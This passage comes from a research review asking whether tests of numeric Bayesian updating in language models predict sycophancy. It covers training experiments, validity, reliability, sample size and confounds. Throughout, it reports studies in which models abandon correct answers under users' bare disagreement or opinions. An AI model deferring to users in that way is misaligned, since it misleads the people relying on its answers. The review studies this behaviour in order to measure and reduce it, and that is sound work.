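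For the fourth requirement, they applied the assistant's exact formula to the beliefs recovered by the probes to choose the flight. After Bayesian teaching, this raised Bayes accuracy by only 0.02, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as the formula could. After oracle teaching, the gain was 0.09, so this model had useful information that it did not use in its recommendations.

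| Requirement | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts like the ideal assistant | Met | Met |
| Represents its beliefs | Met | Met |
| Uses those beliefs | Not met | Partly met |
| Computes its choice from them | Not met | Partly met |

The untrained model met none of the four criteria. The fourth verdict is the least certain, because a close match between the model's choices and the formula's does not show that the model calculates the same way.

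The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are weaker. Altering its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations, and the exact formula outperformed the model by a similar amount after either kind of teaching. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and computed recommendations from the ratings. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of those recommendations from 48 to 72 per cent for Gemma, but only from 34 to 36 per cent for Qwen, even though Qwen's own recommendations improved from 37 to 68 per cent. A large gain on the training task therefore does not guarantee that a model has acquired beliefs it could apply elsewhere.

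### Better beliefs without better decisions

Sycophancy tests usually record the answer a model gives, while many numeric probes record a probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that training can improve one without the other. Their tasks used tables of invented data, weather reports and clinical notes. A model had to estimate the probability of an event and, in a separate conversation, decide whether to act, given stated penalties for false alarms and missed events. For instance, if the penalty is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed event, the model should act whenever the probability is above 20 per cent.

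Researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the model's probabilities more accurate, but improved its decisions much less when it made them separately. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the probabilities almost as inaccurate as before, so the model had probably learned to choose actions directly from the data. When half the training examples rewarded accurate probabilities and half rewarded good decisions, both improved, whether or not the model could see its own estimate when deciding. A model trained to decide with its estimate visible improved less when tested without it.

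The trained models handled costs that were absent from training. But Sun and colleagues trained a separate version for each domain, so the experiment does not show whether training on tables would help with clinical notes. It does suggest that a model trained to report the right probability after a user's claim could still defer to the user in its answer.

### What is known about sycophancy

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on abstract updating and then measures its sycophancy. The training in the closest studies includes user pressure or factual evidence. In BASIL, for example, Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned with answers from their own sycophancy tasks.

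*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used a reward called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The model answers a true-or-false question many times and predicts each time how its other answers will be distributed. An answer earns a higher reward if it is more common than predicted, so the method does not require the true answers. After training, users' pressure changed the model's answers 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent. But the training questions contained users' opinions, so the model was trained directly against sycophancy and the result does not show transfer from another task.

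In the most relevant study, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user merely disagreed, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. They trained four open models on four sets of questions to resist the disagreement, accept the evidence, or do both.

Training models to accept evidence worked in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of those 13, the model also became more sycophantic, giving in more often to bare disagreement. On a set of mathematics problems, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B accepted evidence 15.0 points more often but also gave in 11.7 points more often. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training made it accept evidence 11.5 points more often and give in 26.4 points less often.

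The reverse problem was more common. Training models to resist disagreement succeeded in 12 combinations, but in nine of those it also made them worse at accepting evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to disagreement 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 percentage points less often. Training on both goals still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

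Numeric training might also leave sycophancy unchanged if numeric updating works like learning from examples. When Shapira and colleagues removed parameters that supported sycophancy, learning from examples remained almost intact.

### A design for testing transfer

The missing experiment would start with several copies of one model. The first copy learns to give the ideal probabilities in urn, coin and measurement problems that state the prior and the reliability of the evidence. The second sees the same problems but learns the true outcomes, as in oracle teaching. The third learns to move only half as far in log-odds as Bayes' rule prescribes. With an even prior and a likelihood ratio of 4, for example, the first copy's target is 80 per cent and the third's is 67. A fourth copy trains on arithmetic of similar length and difficulty that involves no updating.

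All the copies should receive the same amount of training in the same answer format. In about half the problems, the correct answer should differ from the one the model initially favours, so that training rewards neither always changing the answer nor always keeping it. If responsiveness to evidence is a general trait, the third copy should become less responsive to users' claims than the first. If all four copies change by the same amount, the change probably comes from further training of any kind.

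The sycophancy test should look nothing like the training, so it would use factual questions, sources described in words, and both single prompts and longer conversations. Given Sun and colleagues' results, the evaluator should ask for answers and probabilities separately. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a way to train a model to write out its beliefs before acting on them, but a gain that depends on that step might disappear in an ordinary chat. The evaluator should also confirm that the first copy has improved on new kinds of numeric problem. Otherwise, unchanged sycophancy would not be evidence about whether numeric updating and resisting sycophancy share a skill.

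The last check is whether a model has become better at updating or just updates less, whatever the evidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 85 per cent (log odds of 1.73) to its answer to a two-option question, and sources of different accuracy contradict it. The table gives invented figures for how far its log odds move.

| Accuracy of the source | Ideal shift | Before training | More stubborn | Better at updating |
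| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.80 |

Before training, the model always moves by more than 1.73, so it changes its answer every time. The stubborn version never changes its answer, and the version that is better at updating does so only for the source with 95 per cent accuracy, as it should. A test that used only uninformative claims would give both trained versions a perfect score, even though the stubborn one now ignores a source that is nearly always right.

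The sources should also be right as often as the prompt states. In Ma, Zou and colleagues' experiment, the user's objections always opposed a correct answer and the notes always supported one, so a model could improve on both measures by getting better at recognising correct answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates pressure from evidence in its training data by combining three levels of pressure with passages that either support or contradict the user's opinion. An evaluator could test models on the same combinations, including those where a supposed Nobel laureate insists on one answer and the evidence favours the other.

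## Establishing whether a numeric probe predicts alignment-relevant judgments

Training a model and retesting it would show whether numeric updating and resistance to sycophancy depend on the same skill. An evaluator who only wants to use a numeric probe as a forecast instead needs scores on the probe to correlate with scores on the judgment of interest across many models, whatever the reason.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have given the same group of models a numeric probe and a separate test of sycophancy, persuasion or values, then checked whether the scores are related.

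*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* comes closest to establishing whether a numeric probe predicts alignment-relevant judgments. GPT-4o and Claude both updated probabilities and rated the fairness of a person who had made a Bayesian judgment. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, because any two points lie on a straight line. Claude also gave that person the lowest possible rating every time, so its ratings had no variation for a probability score to explain.

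Other studies lack a separate numeric probe. Atwell and colleagues scored sycophancy and Bayesian error on the same tasks, so any link between the two could come from those tasks. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* likewise measures updating inside the persuasion game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses models' self-reports instead of a numeric probe and compares them with the models' behaviour, including their answers when a user contradicts them on 52 moral dilemmas.

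Shapira and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between two effects of the same interventions, the drop in deference to users and the drop in deference to credible sources. Ma and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87, between a single model's prior weights and the weights that a fitted observer predicted for it. Neither result supplies the missing evidence on whether a numeric probe predicts alignment-relevant judgments.

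### Why existing results cannot be combined

Papers that report numeric scores rarely cover the same models as papers that report sycophancy scores, so it is hard to combine their results, even though that would take less work. The table includes *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which measured how far different kinds of pressure shifted the answers of 11 commercial models.

| Numeric test (models) | Sycophancy test (models) | Models in common |
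| --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues (5) | Shapira and colleagues (6) | None |
| Ma and colleagues (5) | Huang and Zhang (11) | None |
| Ma and colleagues (5) | *Pander Score* (18) | Gemini 3 Flash |
| BayesBench (9) | Huang and Zhang (11) | GPT-5 Mini |
| Akata and colleagues (11) | Shapira and colleagues (6) | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Akata and colleagues (11) | De Marez and colleagues (56) | Qwen3-14B and at most six others |

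Results from individual models tested on both kinds of task are interesting, but they can't establish whether one predicts the other. Gemini 3 Flash had a Pander Score of 70, close to the top of a range from 12 to 84. It also had the highest prior weight of the five models tested with named variables, which might suggest that it would resist users. GPT-5 Mini had the best total score on BayesBench, and a user's opinion moved it more than it moved any other model that Huang and Zhang tested.

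An evaluator also can't fill the gaps with results from closely related models, such as by pairing Claude Opus 4.6's Pander Score with Claude Opus 4.5's prior weight. Versions from one developer can differ a great deal. For example, Grok-4-1-fast scored 84 and Grok 4.6 scored 34.

The last row of the table looks more promising. Akata and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues both used Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, but they share at most seven models from these three families. Akata and colleagues also compressed every model's parameters to four bits, which can change a model's answers. Qwen3-14B, the one model that both papers name, was the only model above 4 billion parameters that instruction tuning made more vulnerable to its most effective manipulation. With so few models, one unusual model could determine the result.

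### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. They say a test has *construct validity* to the degree that its scores support claims about what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

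*Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing. If evidence weight is a general property of a model, its value on urn problems should agree with its value on coin flips. *Discriminant validity* means that a test does not simply track something else, such as skill at arithmetic. *Predictive validity* means that a test forecasts the outcome an evaluator cares about, such as how a model treats users. A probe can have the first two without the third. For example, urn and coin scores could agree perfectly and still not predict how a model treats users.

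Two tests of the same thing may not agree. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one task, models answered general-knowledge questions and stated their confidence. In the 41 models with enough data, stated confidence scored 0.57 for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that the models assigned to the two options scored 0.76. Within a typical model, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.16. An evaluator who uses stated probabilities in the numeric probe and token probabilities in the sycophancy test may therefore find no relation between the tests simply because the measures differ.

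In another of their tasks, models classified strings of letters and then placed a low or high wager on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same wager, including Gemma 3 27B, which always bet low although it was right 87 per cent of the time. Hou and colleagues then labelled the wagers A and B and swapped the labels. Thirty of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, so the wagers mostly reflected a preference for a label. If a numeric probe and a sycophancy test both use lettered options in a fixed order, such a preference could make their results correlate.

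### Choosing the judgment and the direction in advance

A validation should begin with a written prediction, because "sycophancy" covers behaviours that need not occur together. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs may still flatter users excessively.

Huang and Zhang found a split even within models' responses to disagreement. They asked models whether the action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable, added one line from the user, and asked again. Some lines stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, while others disputed the model's answer without offering a verdict. In a control, they repeated the question without adding a line.

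Different wordings of an opinion produced similar rankings of the ten models, with an average correlation of 0.82, and so did different wordings of a dispute, at 0.88. But the average correlation between opinion rankings and dispute rankings was −0.01. GPT-5 Mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion than after the control, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. The split between opinions and disputes also appeared when Huang and Zhang used 80 new stories and reworded every line.

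If the two kinds of response are unrelated, no single numeric score can predict both well. The squares of the score's correlations with the two cannot add up to more than 1, so a score that correlates 0.8 with one can correlate at most 0.6 with the other. The evaluator has to choose one kind to predict or use a separate score for each.

The format and difficulty of the questions should also be held constant. When Huang and Zhang switched between free replies, yes-or-no questions and lettered options, the opinion rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but the correlations for the dispute rankings were only 0.30 to 0.63. Difficulty mattered even more. An opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict by 26 percentage points across all the stories, but by 92 points on the ten where its repeated answers were most divided.

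Predicting the direction in advance matters because either result can seem to make sense afterwards. A model with a high evidence weight might follow users more, because it responds strongly to everything in the prompt, or less, because it gives little weight to a bare assertion. GPT-5 Mini's results would support the probe under the first explanation but not the second, under which they would be evidence against it. A usable prediction would be that models with a higher evidence weight on urn problems shift further, in log odds, after a claim from a source described as 80 per cent accurate.

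Testing many pairs of numeric scores and alignment measures makes a false positive likely. For example, four numeric scores and five measures of sycophancy give 20 correlations. If none of the relations were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

### Measuring reliability

A test's *reliability* is how closely its scores agree with those from an equivalent version of the test. An evaluator can estimate it by splitting the questions into two halves, correlating the two scores across models, and correcting for each half being shorter than the full test. In CogBattery, reliability was between 0.87 and nearly 1 for 12 of the tasks, but only 0.52 for wagering.

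A test can show a clear average effect and still rank models poorly. If every model moves towards the evidence by almost the same amount, the small differences between them may be mostly noise. Scores based on few questions can also be unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *Pander Score* was 71 over 246 propositions but −94 on the four moral ones, which would suggest it moved sharply away from the user. It would be unwise to validate a forecast about moral judgments with only four propositions.

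Low reliability weakens any correlation between two tests:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. An evaluator might conclude that the probe is a mediocre predictor when the problem is that both tests are too short.

### How many models the comparison needs

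Suppose an evaluator gave a sycophancy test to the five models with known prior weights and found a correlation of 0.87. To calculate the uncertainty, statisticians first convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly Gaussian:

z = ½ × log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

Here z is 1.33 and the standard error is 0.71, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from −0.05 to 2.72, which converts to a correlation between about −0.05 and 0.99. With only five models, even an impressive-looking result is therefore consistent with either an almost perfect forecast or a useless one.

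An evaluator can use the same scale to plan how many models to test. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5 per cent level requires about 3 + (2.80/z)² models, where z is the true correlation on that scale. For a true correlation of 0.5, z is 0.55 and the evaluator needs about 29 models, assuming perfectly reliable tests. The next table shows what happens to a true correlation of 0.6 as the tests become less reliable.

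| Reliability of both tests | Expected correlation | Independent models needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 19 |
| 0.82 | 0.49 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 85 |

Doubling the number of comparable questions raises a reliability of 0.70 to about 0.82, which reduces the number of models needed from 42 to 30. Writing more questions is usually easier than finding 12 more independent models.

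Testing more questions cannot fully substitute for testing more models, though. De Marez and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models using 28,704 paired observations from 87 questions and 23 pairs of models. When they resampled the questions, the 7.0-point fall in flips after tuning had a 95 per cent interval of 5.2 to 8.9. When they treated the 23 pairs as the sample instead, they could no longer be confident that tuning helped, because the direction of the effect varied with model size. The first interval applies to these models on new questions, so it does not show whether the result would hold for new models, as a forecast requires.

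### Models of one family are not independent

The number of models also overstates the evidence when several come from one developer, because they may share training data, methods and sometimes parameters. On the Pander Scores, the four Gemini models scored between 65 and 71 and the three Claude models between 12 and 19. Even with the Grok models included, whose scores vary widely, the results imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between two models from the same developer.

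If models from one family have a correlation of ρ₁ on the numeric probe and ρ₂ on the sycophancy test, and there are m models in each family, then N models are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂)

independent ones when an evaluator tests whether the two scores are related at all. With 0.8 for both correlations, 30 models in six families of five are worth only 30/3.56, or about eight. Adding more models from the same six families can never bring the total above ten. To reach 29, the evaluator would need at least 19 families, however many models each contained.

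Few developers build frontier models, so a well-powered study would have to rely largely on open models. CogBattery used 54 models from 23 families, which shows that this is feasible. But those models had at most 141 billion parameters, and a relation that holds among them might not extend to the strongest commercial systems.

### Removing general capability

General capability could make a numeric probe correlate with sycophancy even if the two had nothing else in common. Imran and colleagues' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size and also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks. In De Marez and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, flip rates fell with size, with correlations of −0.70 or stronger in every group of questions. If both relations held in one sample, size alone would produce a correlation of about 0.91 × −0.70 = −0.64 between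 coherence and flip rate, which would look like good evidence that Bayesian models resist pressure from users.

An evaluator can correct for capability with a *partial correlation*, which estimates the relation between two scores, x and y, among models with the same capability c:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²) × (1 − r_yc²)]

Suppose capability correlates 0.7 with the numeric score and 0.8 with resistance to sycophancy, and the score and resistance have no other connection. Their correlation is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the partial correlation formula reduces it to zero. But if the evaluator's measure of capability has a reliability of only 0.7, the formula leaves a partial correlation of 0.28. A single benchmark is therefore a poor control, and the average of several different ones is safer.

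Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, show how much this correction can change a result. They measured the *entropy floor* of eight open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The entropy floor is the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that a model reaches as a prompt gets longer. They also wrote two synthetic tasks. In one, models had to recognise an ambiguous phrase and resolve it with a hint, and in the other, they had to continue a pattern of symbols. Models with lower entropy did better on the ambiguity task, with a correlation of −0.79.

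That result is weaker than it looks because Chakraborty and colleagues designed the task to reflect entropy and used only 20 distinct questions, each repeated five times. The correlation also varied with the length of the prompts over which they measured entropy. It was −0.44 for prompts of up to 100 tokens, −0.60 for up to 200 and −0.87 for up to 500.

They also compared entropy with scores on TruthfulQA, a test they had not designed. It asks questions on which a model may repeat common falsehoods, so it comes closer to measuring honesty, although no user pressures the model. The correlation was −0.80. After they controlled for model size, it weakened to −0.29, which is not statistically significant. With only eight models, the 95 per cent interval for that figure runs from roughly −0.86 to 0.59, which is too wide to tell whether size explains the whole correlation. Entropy is also an internal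 measurement, so this result does not show that a synthetic task can predict honesty.

Commercial developers often do not publish the size of their models, and size is only a rough guide to capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares ways of extracting underlying abilities from scores on a public leaderboard. A standard method from psychology, which does not account for size, found one dominant ability that seemed to be mostly a stand-in for size. Methods based on scaling laws did not account for measurement error and fitted the observed benchmarks too closely. Kearns built a model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores with some error. Its estimates predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

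Controlling for capability can also remove part of the relationship being tested. If stronger models resist false claims partly because they weigh evidence better, the control removes the effect of that skill too. An evaluator should therefore report the correlation with and without the control. The uncontrolled correlation shows whether the probe predicts sycophancy, and the controlled one shows whether the probe improves on predictions from benchmark scores alone.

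### Predicting families left out of the analysis

The final step is to test the relation on models that weren't used to find it. The evaluator sets aside one model family, fits a formula to the others, predicts the missing family's sycophancy scores, and repeats this for every family. The formula should first use capability alone and then capability plus the numeric score. The probe has predictive value beyond capability if adding the numeric score reliably reduces the prediction errors. Leaving out one model at a time would make the test too easy, because other models from the same family would remain in the data.

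Hou and colleagues did this for the 13 tasks in CogBattery, which they sorted into five groups used by psychologists, such as working memory and metacognition. They predicted each task score for a held-out model family from one general score based on the other 12 tasks, then added the average score on the other tasks in the same group as a second predictor. This reduced the error by 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a 6 per cent increase to a 6 per cent decrease. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 15 per cent of these groupings did at least as well.

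The general score accounted for 39 per cent of the variation between models and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. So general capability was the main thing the tasks had in common, and knowing that tasks shared a psychological label did little to improve a forecast. The fact that an urn problem and a false claim from a user both involve "updating" therefore gives little reason to expect a model's performance on one to predict its response to the other.

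The warning is limited because none of the 13 tasks measured sycophancy or updating from a stated prior. The prediction test could also miss a real effect. Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as distinct as they are in people. The interval for the improvement in prediction excluded zero in only 26 of 100 simulations, although the comparison with arbitrary groupings detected the structure in 97.

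### Whether to expect a relation

The best reason to expect a numeric probe to predict alignment-relevant judgments is that a user's claim is evidence, and a model may handle all evidence in a similar way. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, models that deferred less to users also deferred less to credible sources, and the two behaviours shared some of their parameters. If models use the same process for numeric examples, a probe could measure the strength of that process without any of the social detail.

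But even a perfectly shared process would give only a moderate correlation if models differ in how far they trust users. In the simplest account,

shift in log odds = evidence weight × log likelihood ratio the model assigns to the claim

The numeric probe measures the weight, but the shift is the weight multiplied by a term that depends on trust. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If, on the log scale, trust varies independently of the weight and has three times its variance, the correlation between the weight and the shift is √(1/4), or 0.5. If the tests of weight and shift each have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would fall to 0.35, and detecting it would take about 62 independent models.

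Huang and Zhang's results count against a single process. Their stories had only two possible verdicts, so disputing one supports the other. A model that generally gives evidence a high weight should therefore respond strongly to both opinions and disputes, but the rankings of models on the two were unrelated. The opinion and dispute lines also differed in how confident they sounded, which may explain some of this mismatch. Shapira and colleagues found that learning from arbitrary labels, which many numeric probes use, survived the removal of sycophancy-related parameters. This also counts against a single process.

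Post-training could break a relation that once held. For example, training a model specifically to resist false claims may change its flip rate without affecting its answers about urns. Developers do this to different degrees and change their methods between releases, so a formula fitted to this year's models might fail on next year's. The held-out models should therefore include some released after the evaluator fixed the formula.

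Prior strength is even less likely to carry over than evidence weight, because it depends on the subject. Ma and colleagues' prior weights varied widely between tasks, even though every task used a formula. A model's confidence about soil strength is a poor predictor of its confidence about the date of a battle. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the prior on the factual questions themselves, as De Marez and colleagues did with the truth margin, and using the numeric probe to predict only the shift.

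The sycophancy test could then separate the remaining explanations by presenting each false claim twice, once from a source with a stated accuracy and once from a user who gives none. If the evidence weight predicts the shift only when the prompt states the accuracy, differences in trust probably explain why it fails to predict the shift for ordinary users. If it predicts neither shift, even with reliable tests and enough families, models probably do not apply the same evidence weight to numbers and claims.
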